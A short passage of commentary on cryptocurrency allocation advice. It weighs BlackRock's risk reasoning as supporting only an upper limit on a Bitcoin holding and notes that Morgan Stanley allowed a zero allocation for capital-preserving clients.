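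A commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong. BlackRock's reasoning about risk is sound, but it only supports an upper limit on the position. Of the advisers in the table, only Morgan Stanley plainly included an allocation of zero, for clients who want to preserve their capital. Someone who expects to lose money on Bitcoin has at least as good a reason to hold none.
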